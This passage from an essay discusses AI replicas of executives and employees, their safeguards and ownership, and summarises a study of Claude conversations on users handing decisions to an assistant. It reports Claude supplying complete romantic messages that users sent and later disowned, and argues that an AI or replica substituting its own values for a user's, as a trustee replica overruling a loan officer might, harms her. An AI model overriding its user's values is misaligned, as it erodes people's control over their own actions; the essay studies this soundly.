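The replica with the most detailed limits belongs to Mark Thomas, who runs an IT governance consultancy. He told IT Brew that he spent five weeks building safeguards into it. It has defined decision rights and must pass any decision above a certain threshold to a human. He thinks such replicas aren't ready to deal directly with clients or employees, though Allaire's does. Thomas also says his replica doesn't forget things or become overwhelmed as he does, but that humans still have better ethical judgment.

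Such a threshold limits how much damage one decision can do. It doesn't protect against a replica that is wrong about many small cases, such as one that approves every modest loan to an applicant the officer would have distrusted. A bank should also review a random sample of the decisions below the threshold.

The press reports on Circle, Customers Bank and Meta don't mention any comparison of a replica's decisions with the executive's, though the companies may have made one. Allaire is confident in his replica because of his impression of how it thinks and writes, but a replica can give that impression by sounding like him. He could test the replica with little effort by answering fifty of his employees' questions himself before looking at its answers.

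Some people want the original person. Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School, offered them meetings with his replica, but they told him they wanted to meet Shipley himself. The replica's accuracy didn't matter to them, just as it doesn't matter to the spouse in Danaher and Nyholm's example.

Ordinary employees may have less say than chief executives over what happens to their replicas. Dagens PS's *Skapa en AI-klon*, which draws on a BBC report, describes consultancies that build a replica of every employee from meetings, documents and messages. Colleagues can consult the replica while the employee is on parental leave. It is unsettled whether the employee or the employer owns the replica, and who is liable for its mistakes. If the bank owns the loan officer's replica, it could keep using her judgment after she resigns and change the replica without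 asking her.

### Messages that people later disowned

Most people who let an AI act for them use a general assistant rather than a replica, and it usually has much less information about them than Allaire's replica has about him. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm from relying on an assistant in this way in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Sharma and McCain, two of the four researchers, work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team used software that summarises conversations without showing researchers the users' messages.

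One harm they looked for is an action that doesn't fit the person's own values, including one that someone else takes on her behalf. By values they mean principles that guide a person across many situations, not momentary preferences. In their example, a woman wants to protect a forest but has no time to write to the planners, so she asks an AI to draft her comment. If the draft misstates her position and she sends it, she has acted against her values, even though her beliefs and values haven't changed. They argue that even a benevolent AI can harm a user this way if it substitutes its own values for hers. The same objection applies to a trustee replica that overrules the loan officer's leniency.

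Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what a user values or what she did afterwards, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, such as a user handing over a decision that depends on her values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more common in conversations about relationships and other personal matters. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner, and Claude supplied complete messages with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. The users appeared to send the messages with little or no change.

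Some users who had sent messages drafted by the AI came back and said they regretted it. They said things like "it wasn't me" and wished they had trusted their intuition. This is direct evidence that people can disown what an AI wrote for them, but it doesn't show how common such regret is, because it comes only from users who returned and mentioned it.

Users were also more likely than average to give a thumbs-up to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for harm. These ratings come only from users who chose to leave feedback, and some of them may have wanted to hand the decision over. But someone who approves of a message when she first reads it may feel differently once her partner has replied. Anyone testing the loan officer's replica should therefore ask for her opinion again some weeks later, when she has had to explain its decisions to the applicants.
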